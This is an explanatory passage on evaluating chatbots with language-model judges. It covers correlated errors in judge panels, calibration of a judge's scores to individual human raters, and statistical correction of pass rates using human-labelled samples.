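Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far judges' errors overlap. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This is not a dialogue task, but 100 people had labelled each item. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of r, their votes are worth about

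k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. By the same formula, a panel of any size would be worth at most 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The panel did beat its average member, which was right about 67.5% of the time, so voting helps somewhat when a developer doesn't know which judge is best.

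In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found similar overlap on dialogue when they compared three language models with two typed decision models, Jev and Decider. They took each decision model's 84 most confident errors, 12 from each of seven datasets, four of which contain dialogue. Although typed decision models write no text, the median verdict of the three language models repeated 73 of Decider's 84 errors and 82 of Jev's.

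Some repetition would occur by chance, because judges that are all slightly harsh will often choose the same low rating. Rao and Callison-Burch estimated that if errors were independent, single verdicts would match Decider's wrong answers 48% of the time, but they matched 86.5% of the time.

The table shows how the median of the three language models did on the four dialogue datasets. The single judge is the most accurate of the three models and Jev. It has an advantage because it was chosen after the results were known.

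| Dataset | Best single judge | Median of three models | Ratings on which all four judges were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FED, single turns | 65.3% | 65.1% | 22.7% |
| FED, whole dialogues | 60.5% | 57.4% | 30.5% |
| Topical Chat replies | 70.9% | 70.9% | 17.2% |
| Persona Chat replies | 74.6% | 73.9% | 24.0% |

No panel in the study was significantly more accurate than the best single judge. On the ratings in the last column, all four verdicts were wrong, so no method of choosing among them could have helped.

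Some of these errors may be matters of taste. On Persona Chat, Jev's most confident mistakes were replies it rated dull and people rated at least somewhat interesting. Of the 72 Decider errors with several human ratings, the raters were unanimous on only 5. But the errors also overlapped on HealthBench, where physicians were unanimous on 11 of Jev's 12 most confident errors. The language models repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with the 10 expected if their errors were independent.

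Developers can use disagreement within a panel to choose which replies a person should check, but not to determine which judge is right. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), five judges graded a chatbot that coaches dental hygiene students, and one reported hallucinations that the other four did not. No dental expert has graded the replies, so it is still unclear whether that judge raised false alarms or the other four missed real errors.

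### Learning how each rater scores

Human ratings can also teach a program to translate a judge's answers into the scores that particular people would give. LLM-Rubric, the method that Hashemi and colleagues developed, works like this:

1. For each of the nine questions about a conversation, the program records the probability that the judge gives to every allowed answer, not just the most likely one.
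2. A small neural network takes all these probabilities as input. Some of its settings apply to every rater and others to one rater only, so it can learn that a certain person rarely gives a 4.
3. For a chosen rater, the network estimates the probability of each satisfaction score from 1 to 4.
4. The prediction is the average of those scores, weighted by probability. With 10% for a score of 2, 60% for 3 and 30% for 4, it is 3.2.

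The researchers trained the network on 741 ratings of simulated conversations about Microsoft's Azure cloud service and tested it on 223 real conversations, which the users had rated themselves. The judge was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now long out of date. The error in the table is the root mean square error, in points on the four-point scale.

| Prediction of the user's satisfaction | Error | Correlation |
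|---|---|---|
| The judge's own satisfaction score | 0.901 | 0.143 |
| The average rating, for every conversation | 0.82 | None |
| Network using only the satisfaction question | 0.784 | 0.211 |
| Network using all nine questions, same settings for every rater | 0.601 | 0.198 |
| Network using all nine questions, with settings for each rater | 0.422 | 0.350 |
| The same, plus the rater's own answers to the other eight questions | 0.289 | 0.717 |

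Before calibration, the judge did worse than simply giving every conversation the average rating. The full method cut the judge's error by more than half, and much of the gain came from learning the habits of individual raters.

The error of 0.422 is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.350. Guessing the average gives an error of 0.82, so an error of 0.422 would normally imply a correlation of about 0.86. Both figures could be right if the correlations were calculated separately for each rater, because a network that learns a rater's usual score can have a low error without ranking that rater's conversations well. The correlation is the safer guide for choosing the better of two conversations, and 0.350 is low.

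The last row of the table suggests that the judge's answers to the detailed questions were the main weakness, because the network predicted satisfaction well when it had the rater's own answers. Hashemi and colleagues suggest improving the judge's answers with better prompts, further training or a larger judge.

A judge that predicts satisfaction better would not necessarily detect false statements better. Hashemi and colleagues also tested FActScore, which estimates the share of a text's statements that retrieved documents support, and found that its correlation with satisfaction was only 0.216. A ferry passenger who does not yet know that the check-in time is wrong may well give the conversation a 4, and a network trained on such ratings would learn to do the same.

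### Correcting the pass rate

If people label a sample of conversations, a developer can measure the judge's error rates and use them to correct its overall pass rate. Sensitivity is the share of good conversations that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad ones that it rejects. The conversations that pass are a mixture of good ones and bad ones:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

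Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, who used it to estimate how common a condition is when the test for it is imperfect.

Suppose a judge passes 80% of 1,000 conversations, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. The corrected rate is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73%. About 727 conversations are good, and the judge passed about 691 of them. It also passed about 109 of the 273 bad ones.

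The formula doesn't identify those 109 conversations. Every conversation keeps its original verdict, so about one in seven of those that passed is still bad. The correction is useful for reporting how good a chatbot is, but not for finding its mistakes or choosing which replies to train on.

The corrected rate is also less certain than it looks, because the error rates are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give its variance as approximately

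[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/b + t² × s(1 − s)/g] / (s + c − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate over n conversations, t is the corrected rate, s is the sensitivity measured on g good conversations, and c is the specificity measured on b bad ones. With 100 labelled conversations of each kind, the 95% interval in the example runs from about 64% to 81%, or 9 points either way. If people had labelled 200 randomly chosen conversations and the developer had used those labels alone, without the judge, the interval would have been 6 points either way.

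Correcting a judge's verdicts against human labels is worthwhile when the judge is accurate enough to make the estimate more precise than the same number of human labels alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes, and none was accurate enough, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, where the verdicts were easier, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

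### When the labels come from other conversations

The correction assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the labelled conversations as on the rest. It still works if the share of good conversations differs between the two groups, but generally not if their difficulty differs. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges grade much less accurately on questions they cannot answer themselves, so labels from easy questions lead to an overestimate of the judge's accuracy.

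Suppose the judge in the example rejects 90% of bad replies to easy questions but only 60% of bad replies to the test questions. A developer with labels only for easy questions would calculate (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1), or about 82%. The true rate is 73%, so the corrected figure is further from the truth than the uncorrected 80%.

The judge's error rates can also differ between chatbots. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on exam questions using the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0 for a judge no better than chance. On biology questions, the denominator for the judge Mistral Large was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Dividing by 0.09 magnifies any mistake in the estimated error rates about elevenfold. When Fiedler used labels for one model's answers to correct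 the scores of both, the corrected scores in one case favored the worse model with high confidence.

A developer comparing two chatbots therefore needs human labels for a random sample of each one's test conversations. The labelers also have to know the facts. If they believe the assistant's false claim that the ferry company closes check-in 30 minutes before departure, they will label the wrong reply as good. The judge's approval of that reply will then count as correct, and the formula will leave the error in the pass rate.
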